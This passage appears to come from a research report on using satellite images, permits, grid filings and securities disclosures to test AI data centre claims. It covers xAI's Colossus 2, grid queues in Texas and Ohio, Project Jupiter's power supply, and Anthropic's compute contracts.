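| December 2025 | At least 27 (495 MW) | The NAACP's lawsuit |
| April 2026 | 33 | The groups behind the lawsuit |
| After the lawsuit | 46 | The state regulator, as reported by Cleanview |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 (about 1,300 MW) | Cleanview's count from satellite images |

The increase from 27 turbines to 33 matches the six that the Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI added in March. xAI was still adding turbines that spring, but Cleanview treats the regulator's count of 46 as a correction of the groups' 33. If Cleanview is right, the campaigners undercounted, even though they had a motive to exaggerate.

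On 10 March 2026, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines. It covers 17 turbines of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW, about 1,240 MW altogether. xAI had not installed any of them by mid-May. They are separate from the 59 turbines in the table, so it would be wrong to subtract 41 from 59 and conclude that 18 lacked permits. Any of the 59 that were running relied on the regulator's exemption for temporary machines.

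That exemption is now before a federal court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, and in May it asked the court to order the turbines shut down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. xAI had a reason to stress its dependence on the turbines because it was fighting a shutdown, but its statement is consistent with Cleanview's finding that Colossus 2 had no other source of power.

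On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" exempt from permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but found that this did not bind the court. The decision lets the case continue but does not settle whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*).

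The Justice Department has also tried to stop the case. The court rejected one request on 19 October. In another claim, the department has asked for a declaration that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The Southern Environmental Law Center has separately appealed against the March permit.

### One gigawatt in January 2026

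In mid-January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April, Teslarati reported. In July 2025, he had posted that the plan was for 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, according to LatestLY (2025).

Epoch AI replied on 19 January that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 such chips at full power, even in winter. It had found about 350 MW of cooling capacity and expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, according to an article on the website 3DTested.

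The size of the gap can be calculated from SpaceX's S-1, which gives 210 MW for the site's first 110,000 chips, or 1.91 kilowatts per chip. The second line below also applies Epoch AI's IT overhead factor of 1.14.

power for 550,000 chips: 550,000 × 1.91 kW ≈ 1,050 MW

chips that 350 MW could cool: 350 MW ÷ (1.91 kW × 1.14) ≈ 160,000

The first result, the power that the planned number of chips would draw, probably explains Musk's gigawatt figure. The second overstates how many chips the cooling could serve, because it leaves out the heat from power supplies and lighting. Even so, it comes to less than a third of the 550,000 chips.

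The turbines provide a second test that does not depend on the cooling model. If the lawsuit is right that xAI had 495 MW of generation at Southaven by the end of December, the whole data centre could draw only about half a gigawatt, cooling included. The lawsuit's figure may leave out some turbines, as the later count did. But raising it by 40%, the increase from 33 to 46, still gives less than 700 MW.

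Outside checkers got their best result in this case on the site's first cluster, because they published an accurate estimate months before the S-1 gave investors the company's figure. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers in place by 22 August 2025 and estimated the cooling at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX later reported about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW.

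### What the securities filing adds

In its S-1, SpaceX said it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, then added a second, of 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 MW, in 64 days. It expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 more GB300 chips and over 400 MW. These figures appear in management's discussion of the business, and Epoch AI quotes the same passage from page 76 of the original filing.

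SpaceX calls these megawatts "compute power" without defining the term. Epoch AI takes it to mean the power of the AI servers alone. The chip formula from the previous section supports this reading: 110,000 chips at 1.2 kilowatts, times the server overhead of 1.53, comes to 202 MW, close to the 210 MW in the filing. Multiplying by 1.14 then gives IT power:

first cluster: 210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW

with the second cluster: 430 MW × 1.14 = 490 MW

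with the next phase: 830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW

These figures exactly match those in Epoch AI's timeline for 13 January, 6 April and 15 June 2026. Epoch AI used satellite images to decide when each cluster was ready, but it took the sizes from SpaceX, so the match is not independent evidence that the megawatts in either the S-1 or the timeline are right.

Some of the evidence is independent. Epoch AI published its objection in January, four months before the filing. It also calculated that in June the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both estimates are slightly below 946 MW, but the differences are well within the method's usual error.

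SpaceX also told investors that the two sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". The clusters it lists do not add up to that unless the next phase counts:

clusters already online: 130 + 210 + 220 = 560 MW

with the next phase: 560 + 400 = 960 MW

The list is incomplete because it includes only the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. At the filing's power per chip, the 230,000 chips that Musk reported there would draw about 317 MW. Adding the first two clusters at Colossus 2 gives 747 MW, so SpaceX would still need about 250 MW from a phase that the same paragraph describes as yet to come. Epoch AI judged that whole phase complete from an image taken two weeks after SpaceX filed the amendment on 1 June, so part of it may already have been running at the time of filing, and the word "provide" was at worst slightly premature.

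SpaceX's claim that it was the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster is much harder to fault. The glossary defines the phrase to include facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a half-finished site qualifies if its planned capacity is that large.

### How early was the gigawatt?

Musk did not say in his post whether the gigawatt meant IT power or facility power, or whether it included Colossus 1, which xAI uses as part of the same cluster. The table compares each reading with Epoch AI's figures, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 and 340 MW of IT power at Colossus 1.

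| Reading | 13 January | 6 April | 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, IT power | 239 MW | 490 MW | 946 MW |
| Colossus 2, facility power | 335 MW | 686 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Both sites, IT power | 579 MW | 830 MW | 1,286 MW |
| Both sites, facility power | 811 MW | 1,162 MW | 1,800 MW |

The data centres had not reached a gigawatt in January under any reading of Musk's post. Under the most generous reading, they reached it by early April, less than three months after the post. Colossus 2 alone came close to a gigawatt of IT power by mid-June, five months after the post. The real dates may be somewhat earlier, because a satellite image shows only that a change had happened by the day it was taken. Musk's claim was months early, but the data centres did later reach a gigawatt. In August 2026, SpaceX's quarterly report put its computing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder.

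xAI can fairly say that its critics tended to underrate its speed. SpaceX compares the 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2 with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100 MW data centre. The comparison flatters xAI, because it began with existing buildings at both sites, but few other developers have added power so fast. On the turbines, xAI relied on what a state regulator had told it, and a judge accepted that the regulator had done so.

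Epoch AI's own November 2025 forecast was too early. It expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, but by the table's figures the site was still at 686 MW in April. When Epoch AI challenged Musk, it gave a revised forecast of May, which falls between the April and June images and was probably about right.

Colossus 2 missed the other target in Musk's January post, 1.5 gigawatts in April. In mid-May the turbines at Southaven could generate about 1.3 gigawatts at most, and the site had no grid power. Epoch AI now expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027, ten months after the date Musk gave.

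## What do energy contracts and grid filings show about whether a site will open on time?

A data centre cannot open without electricity, which often takes longer to arrange than the building takes to construct. Large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which covers research by the data firm Sightline Climate. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report that the wait for a new grid connection is seven to ten years in several American cities. They also report that most of the critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive and that one transformer part takes three to five years.

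An outsider who finds out when a site will get power knows the earliest date it can open, whatever the company has announced. Developers who don't want to wait for the grid can generate power on site, as xAI did in Memphis, but that also leaves records.

### From announcement to working connection

A site's power supply usually passes through six stages. Each one tends to cost the developer more than the one before, so records from later stages are better evidence that the site will open on time.

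| Stage | Where outsiders can look | What is usually missing or blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press releases and company posts | Proof of land, power or a customer |
| Interconnection request, an application to connect a large new user | Totals from utilities and grid operators | The applicant's name and the exact site |
| Signed supply agreement with a deposit | Utilities' letters to regulators and reports to investors | Prices and often the customer's name |
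| Regulator's approval | The case file, or docket, at the state utility commission | Prices and details of the customer's demand |
| Substation built | Satellite images | How much of its capacity the site can use |
| Power flowing | Grid operators' totals, thermal images, company statements | How much each site draws |

The order can vary. A regulator may approve standard terms for all large customers, called a tariff, before any of them signs a contract.

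A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular producer, who may be far from the data centre. It is evidence that the company will spend money on electricity, but not that any particular site will have power by a particular date. For example, a company with a site in Ohio can buy the output of a wind farm in Texas, whose grid is almost separate from the rest of the country's. The wind farm's electricity goes to users in Texas, and the Ohio site still needs a connection and a contract with its local utility. By contrast, Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Meta's deal with the utility Entergy in Louisiana as one in which Meta pays the full cost of building and running a dedicated power plant, which ties the money to one site.

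### Texas: 474 GW of requests, 6 GW running

Interconnection requests are the weakest of the official records, and Texas has the most of them. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, had 63 GW of requests from large users at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott put the total at about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centres. Texas has never used more than about 85 GW at once.

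Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the queue as it stood in April 2026:

| Status | GW |
|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
| Met the planning requirements | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, but not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |

Only 1.3% of the requested capacity, or 5.9 GW, was running. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each running project at its highest recorded demand. The projects did not all peak at the same time, so their combined demand has probably never reached 5.9 GW.

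The queue grew so large partly because joining it was nearly free. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* explains that until recently a company only had to fill out an information form, and speculators applied without the money or approvals to build anything. Serious developers may also apply more than once if the wait is long and applications are cheap. A developer that wants one 500 MW site may ask four utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first, which adds 2,000 MW of demand to the queues.

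A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove they control the land and pay a study fee of at least $100,000. These requirements deter applicants with no money, but at Epoch AI's usual figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the minimum fee is only about 1/380,000 of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Signed contracts can also look inflated. The utility AEP Texas alone reports 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that comply with the law, nearly half the state's record demand. The company warns that the timing depends on available resources.

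ERCOT is now sorting the larger projects, those of 75 MW and above, in a joint study called Batch Zero. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave state legislators a preliminary count as of 28 July:

- Base load: 65 GW. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) reserves this group mainly for projects that have completed earlier studies or are already in approved transmission plans.
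- Allocated load: 114 GW, which will share whatever capacity the study finds.
- Undecided between the two: 25 GW.
- Left out for lack of a technical model: 20 GW.
- Left out for lack of a qualifying study: 274 GW.

These add up to 498 GW, more than Abbott's total from six days later, so the two counts probably differ in date or definition. Over half of the capacity is outside the study by either count.

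Outsiders can also use Batch Zero to test opening dates. It will allocate power year by year from 2028 to 2032, so a project in the allocated group probably can't open on grid power in 2027. But it is hard to find out which group a project is in. ERCOT sent its provisional decisions to the utilities on 3 September, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), and ERCOT's public reports give totals, merging any group of fewer than five customers to protect their data.

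Political decisions can also change the dates without any advance sign in the filings. On 3 August, Texas Governor Abbott ordered regulators to verify every data centre project's owner, power needs and plans for on-site generation before letting it advance. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026), and the report is due on 10 December. State environmental regulators had resumed work on data centre permits by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). In its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT kept the study's deadline of 9 April 2027 but left open the possibility of a request to extend it.

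When ERCOT officials presented a forecast of nearly 368 GW of demand by 2032, they said it was probably too high, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026). For an earlier forecast, ERCOT discounted requests based on how similar ones had turned out and moved opening dates back by 180 days, S&P Global reported in June 2025. An investigator with no other evidence could start by assuming the same 180-day delay.

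### How PJM discounts the requests

PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, publishes its discounts in more detail. Each year it asks utilities how much demand large new users will add. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) explains how PJM reduces those estimates. PJM calls a project "firm" if the customer has signed a supply or construction agreement, and "non-firm" otherwise. It then assumes that a data centre will use 70% of the capacity it requested, unless the utility can support another figure, and will take at least three years to reach that level.

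For a request of 1,000 MW, the calculation in most of PJM's zones runs:

firm: 1,000 MW × 0.7 = 700 MW, after three years or more

non-firm, before 2030: 0 MW

non-firm, from 2030: 1,000 MW × 0.7 × 0.5 = 350 MW

PJM often reduces the last figure again so that the total fits national forecasts of data centre growth. PJM's board wrote in a letter to its members that the result was "significantly lower" than what the utilities had submitted. PJM (2025) also confirms that near-term years need firm commitments.

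In its January 2026 forecast, PJM cut its expected peak for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, partly because of this vetting, according to Utility Dive. It also raised its long-term forecast, to about 222 GW by 2036. Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) attributes more of the near-term reduction to large users than to the economy or electric cars, and calls the duplicate requests that PJM wanted to remove "ghost projects".

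PJM (2026) compared the large-user demand it had forecast for July 2025 with the demand utilities measured. Across the zones in its chart, the forecast totalled about 7.7 GW and observed demand about 8.2 GW, so the forecast was about 5% too low. The forecast was fairly easy to get right because PJM made it only months ahead, when many of the data centres were already running. Still, the result shows that near-term demand can exceed a forecast even while the queue is full of projects that will never be built. PJM leaves out figures that would reveal a single customer's use, so outsiders can't use the chart to confirm when a particular site switched on.

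The discounts depend on what the utilities choose to submit. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, objected that utilities use widely varying standards for including a project and don't disclose important details of them. For the 2027 forecast, PJM (2026) is asking who owns each facility, where it is, and whether the developer has secured the land and permits. If PJM published those answers, outsiders could trace duplicate requests themselves.

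### What happened in Ohio when applicants had to pay

In 2023, AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centres because it had too many requests. In May 2024, it asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, to approve stricter terms for data centres. In testimony quoted by POWER, a trade magazine, an AEP Ohio executive said that over 50 customers had made inquiries and preliminary requests for more than 90 sites and 30,000 MW.

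AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff and the state's consumer advocate filed a settlement on 23 October 2024, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute. Technology companies wanted shorter contracts and more flexibility, but the regulator adopted the settlement on 9 July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). The case took 14 months, and anyone following the docket could read the proposed terms for most of that time.

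Those terms make a false or careless request expensive. A new data centre above 25 MW must pay for up to 85% of the capacity it contracts for, even if it uses less, compared with 65% under the old rules, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer that contracts for 100 MW and uses 20 MW could pay for 85 MW. The contract covers up to four years while demand grows, then at least eight more. A customer that leaves early must pay three years of charges, and customers without strong credit must put up collateral worth half of their minimum charges, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

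| Step | Capacity | Share of the original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries and preliminary requests | 30,000 MW | 100% |
| Developers paid for a formal study | 13,023 MW | 43% |
| Developers signed contracts by February 2026 | 5,642 MW | 19% |

Utility officials quoted in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) said the new rules had separated real projects from "tire kickers".

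The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for part of the grid, disputes that AEP Ohio's forecast has become more accurate. It told a reporter that the utility had used the 30,000 MW figure only in public statements, never for planning, and had not reduced the forecast it gives PJM (The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026)). The 2024 testimony supports the claim about planning, because the company was then projecting only 5,000 MW in central Ohio by 2030. As for the PJM forecast, AEP Ohio told the regulator that it would now use the smaller total for PJM's transmission planning. Outsiders can check this against its next submission.

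The missing 81% may include real projects whose developers built in another state, decided to generate their own power, or found a 12-year contract too risky. Still, the result is a good reason to give little weight to a request without a signed contract. A signed contract under the new terms deserves far more weight, although it doesn't fix an opening date. AEP Ohio had signed 12,219 MW of contracts under the older, looser terms, and it doesn't expect the combined total under old and new terms, almost 18,000 MW, to be online until 2035.

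### How many projects are late?

Three research firms have tried to measure delay in 2026, and they disagree mainly because they start from different lists of projects.

SynMax, a satellite analytics company, supplied the data for a Financial Times report on 16 April that almost 40% of US data centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* puts the threshold for a delay at more than three months and reports that the companies denied being behind. SynMax says it checks over 680 locations every week with satellites and thermal drones (SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*). It uses no permits and no interviews with developers or contractors, according to SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on what companies say, but the method can miss a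 problem with a power contract or a pipeline until work on the site slows down. The same post also says that about 40% of projects are running behind schedule, which is a stronger claim than the Financial Times's "at risk".

SynMax also found that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. This is weaker evidence of delay than it sounds, because a project due in December 2027 still had 20 months left in April 2026. A builder who needs 12 to 18 months could start later and still finish on time.

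The July estimate came from Currence, an energy data firm that tracks 777 announced projects of more than 50 MW. According to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), Currence estimated that about 16 GW was due in 2026, only 5 GW of it was under construction, and 30% to 50% would probably be late. Sightline Climate's February report had the same build times and the same figure of 11 GW without visible construction, so the two should count as one finding.

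Currence's numbers are also hard to reconcile. If construction of 11 GW had not started by late July and takes at least a year, none of it can open in 2026, and 69% of the capacity will be late. Either the firm's estimate of the late share is too low or the firm has missed a lot of construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction. By SemiAnalysis's count from satellite images, the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They also object to Sightline's choice of projects. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus named Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but images show no work on the site. A tracker that accepts the announced date must count those 300 MW as late, whereas SemiAnalysis never expected them in 2026, so its forecast shows no delay. At CloudBurst's site in San Marcos, Texas,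 some trackers count 1.2 GW as due in 2026, although the company promised only 50 MW by then.

SemiAnalysis supports its case by noting that its forecast of capacity at the large cloud companies' own sites at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. A stable forecast can still be wrong, so the capacity running at the end of 2026 will be better evidence.

All three firms sell this kind of data. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) addresses investors and suppliers, and SemiAnalysis gains customers if readers distrust cheaper forecasts. SynMax and SemiAnalysis both keep their project-by-project results for clients, so outsiders cannot settle the argument by comparing the lists.

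Currence's figures for 2025 may be the most useful ones for someone checking a new claim. More than a quarter of expected capacity missed its date that year, and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. That suggests starting odds of slightly less than 2 to 1 that an announced date will hold, though the odds should be better for an experienced builder with a committed customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as serious once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. Outsiders can often check all three in public records.

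British data centers face delays too. More than 40% of those due by the end of 2027 had not broken ground, according to SynMax's *UK Data Center Delays are Coming*. The average British project is only 22 MW, so each one is harder to spot from above.

### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI measures how long large American sites take to build, not whether companies kept their promises. It records when land clearing or construction began, when the first part of the site was running, and when the whole site reached 1 GW of facility power. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Company statements are hard to compare with these dates because some companies use "operational" to mean that the site has power, and others use it to mean that the computers are working.

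The time a site takes to grow from its first cluster to a gigawatt varies widely. Colossus 2 went from its first cluster to over a gigawatt of facility power in about five months. At Stargate Abilene, a year after the first building was running, the buildings delivered came to only about 865 MW. A promise to reach a gigawatt in five months could therefore be met, but it needs strong evidence, such as generators already on site.

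A small project can be delayed just as badly for reasons unrelated to the grid. The cloud company Nebius and its builder DataOne announced in March 2025 that their New Jersey site would have 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took longer than building the shell. In September, an executive said delivery of the full 50 MW building was imminent. SemiAnalysis's satellite image from 15 December showed workers still installing the chillers for the building's second half, so about 25 MW was running, a quarter of what the companies had promised by the end of the year.

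### Sites that make their own power

Grid records are much less useful when a site generates its own electricity. According to Currence, projects that use on-site generation for some or all of their power are under 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. An investigator who finds no interconnection request for one of these sites has learned little about whether it will open. Air permits, turbine orders and gas pipelines are better evidence in these cases.

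Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus planned for Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how much those records can reveal. The developer STACK Infrastructure is building it for Oracle, and the public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and the site operating by late 2026. Two gas-fired power plants on the site were to supply everything. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced what happened next:

| Date | Event |
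|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | The state environment department receives air permit applications for both plants |
| December 2025 | The department finds that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, against the 250-ton limit for a simpler permit |
| 29 January 2026 | The pipeline company Transwestern asks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast approval of a gas line, which its contract requires by 15 August |
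| 20 March | The state land office refuses to let the pipeline cross its land |
| 23 March | The environment department orders a public hearing and moves its decision from April to 21 July |
| 27 April | Oracle withdraws the turbine applications and applies to use fuel cells instead |
| 15 May | FERC opens a full review of the pipeline |

The public schedule was in doubt by December. Apart from the emissions, the application for one plant listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase", so Oracle evidently had not secured them. Turbines can take years to arrive. By late March, the earliest possible permit date left about five months to finish a power plant before the end of 2026. The May review made the August pipeline date unrealistic.

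On 10 June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts first power in 2029. The filings are strong evidence against a 2026 start and make early 2027 look unlikely, but the 2029 forecast rests on SemiAnalysis's judgement of how long the review and construction will take. Transwestern has stated in sworn filings that no other workable route exists, although it has an interest in persuading the regulator that it needs this one.

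The pipeline filing also indicates the size of the site. It covers 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, and a dekatherm contains about 1.055 gigajoules of heat:

400,000 × 1.055 GJ ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.9 GW of heat

If the fuel cells turn about half of the gas's energy into electricity, the pipeline could support roughly 2.4 GW. That is an upper limit, because a developer may order a bigger pipe than it needs at first.

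The switch from turbines to fuel cells will make the site harder to track through air permits. Oracle expects the fuel cells to emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with the roughly 250 tons it had requested for each turbine plant. A plant that pollutes less usually faces a shorter review with fewer public documents. The gas supply is harder to reduce than the emissions, so for sites like this one the pipeline docket may become the best public record of when the power will arrive.

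## What do purchase records and business partners' filings reveal?

A pipeline company, rather than Oracle or OpenAI, provided the best public record of Project Jupiter's gas supply. Similarly, if an AI developer doesn't disclose a deal for chips or computing capacity, the supplier, landlord or investor may still have to. In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares must publish quarterly accounts and report certain major events within days. Anyone can read these filings for free on EDGAR, the database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An investigator can therefore start looking for a private developer's purchases in the filings of its publicly traded suppliers.

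### What SpaceX disclosed about Anthropic

When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, it gave no price, duration or exit terms. SpaceX published them two weeks later in its S-1. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Memphis sites, with a reduced fee in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total that most readers saw.

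The passage that Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted on his blog from the first version had no chip count. In its June amendment, SpaceX put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic had counted over 220,000 at Colossus 1, which leaves roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2, about the size of one of the clusters there. The price per chip follows:

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 chips ≈ $3,850 per chip per month

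$3,850 ÷ 730 hours ≈ $5.27 per chip per hour

This is an average over several types of chip, and it also pays for storage, networking and ordinary processors.

According to the amendment, either side could give 90 days' notice to end the deal, but only after the first three months. On X, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease. Six months at the full rate comes to $7.5 billion, a sixth of the $45 billion in the headline, and the rest depended on both companies choosing to continue.

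The contract also shows that Anthropic relies on a competitor, SpaceX, which makes Grok. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the Colossus capacity was for inference, meaning running finished models for customers, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders can't check this from the contract, because the monthly fee would be the same if Anthropic trained new models there or left some of the chips idle.

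### Identifying an unnamed customer

The SEC's staff asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Its lawyers argued that the business did not substantially depend on the deal, which either side could end with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX could easily rent the chips to someone else. As a result, outsiders have a summary of the terms but not the contract itself.

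The summary soon went out of date. Anthropic (2026) described a much larger arrangement in its own S-1, filed on 26 October. It would pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company could give notice on one agreement before January 2027, or on the other before March 2027. SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus, so anyone who read only SpaceX's filings would have underestimated the new monthly rate by 60%.

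SpaceX's quarterly reports do mention a "Customer B". American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but they let it withhold the name. In the third quarter of 2026, Customer B supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue of $14.575 billion:

0.345 × $14.575 billion ≈ $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month

That falls between the June rate and the December rate, as expected if capacity was still growing. Anthropic separately reported spending $5.0 billion on short-term computing that quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Google, the other obvious candidate, pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, or $2.76 billion a quarter, which is too little for it to be Customer B. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic.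 Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, but the arithmetic makes the report very likely right.

Outsiders have misidentified an unnamed customer before. In September 2025, the chip designer Broadcom told investors that an unnamed new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI hardware. Many analysts and reporters assumed it was OpenAI because OpenAI was known to be designing a chip with Broadcom. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the customer was Anthropic and that it had since ordered another $11 billion. Unlike with Customer B, nobody had a matching figure from the buyer's side to support the guess.

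### Which partners are worth reading

A deal is more likely to appear in a partner's filings if it is large compared with the partner's own business. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC that year and found 18 relationships:

| Who named the other company | Relationships |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Only Anthropic | 8 |
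| Only the partner | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, is one of the four partners that named Anthropic without being named in return. Anthropic has committed to pay it about $11.6 billion over seven years, or $1.66 billion a year, which is 39% of Akamai's revenue. Google's contract is ten times as large but worth only about 4% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, whose filings refer to "a private company". Amazon is an exception, since it names Anthropic even though the contract is worth only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

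An investigator should therefore read small suppliers' filings first. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf, which leases out data centre space, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Others can check the place, size and date with satellite images. But this method misses some deals. A contract with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings.

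### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, but Microsoft owns a large part of it. Under the equity method, an investor with significant influence over a company adds its share of that company's profit or loss to its own results. Microsoft reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, so the simplest estimate of OpenAI's total loss is:

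$3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $11.5 billion

Several news outlets published a figure close to this, but the calculation has two faults. The 27% stake dates from a restructuring in late October, after the quarter had ended. Microsoft put its earlier stake at 32.5%, before counting OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, so the right share was probably between the two. The $3.1 billion is also what remained after the loss had lowered Microsoft's tax bill. Before tax it was roughly $4 billion:

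$4 billion ÷ 0.325 ≈ $12.3 billion

$4 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $14.8 billion

The two faults partly cancel out, so the simple estimate is not far off. Either way, OpenAI lost more than $10 billion in a quarter.

A developer's net loss can include large changes in the value of its financial instruments, so a loss of that size doesn't mean that OpenAI spent $10 billion more than it earned. In an extreme case, Anthropic had a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of only $567 million, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Someone who inferred Anthropic's spending on computing from its net loss would have been wrong by many billions of dollars.

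Two companies can also value the same asset differently. Amazon holds convertible notes from Anthropic, which are loans that can turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors point out that on 30 September 2026, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some gap is normal, because the borrower's figure also reflects its own credit risk. Payments and chip counts are easier to compare across filings than valuations, which depend on each company's method.

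### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's S-1 gives a much fuller account of its purchases than its partners' filings do. The main agreements differ in how firmly they bind the company, as Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains:

| Arrangement | Amount | What would let Anthropic pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, to May 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | A serious breach that Microsoft doesn't remedy, or capacity it never delivers |
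| Google, to July 2033 | About $114.5 billion | A serious breach that Google doesn't remedy |
| Amazon, to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | A serious breach that Amazon doesn't remedy |
| SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| More capacity on Google's TPU chips, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Less capacity delivered, or lower prices |

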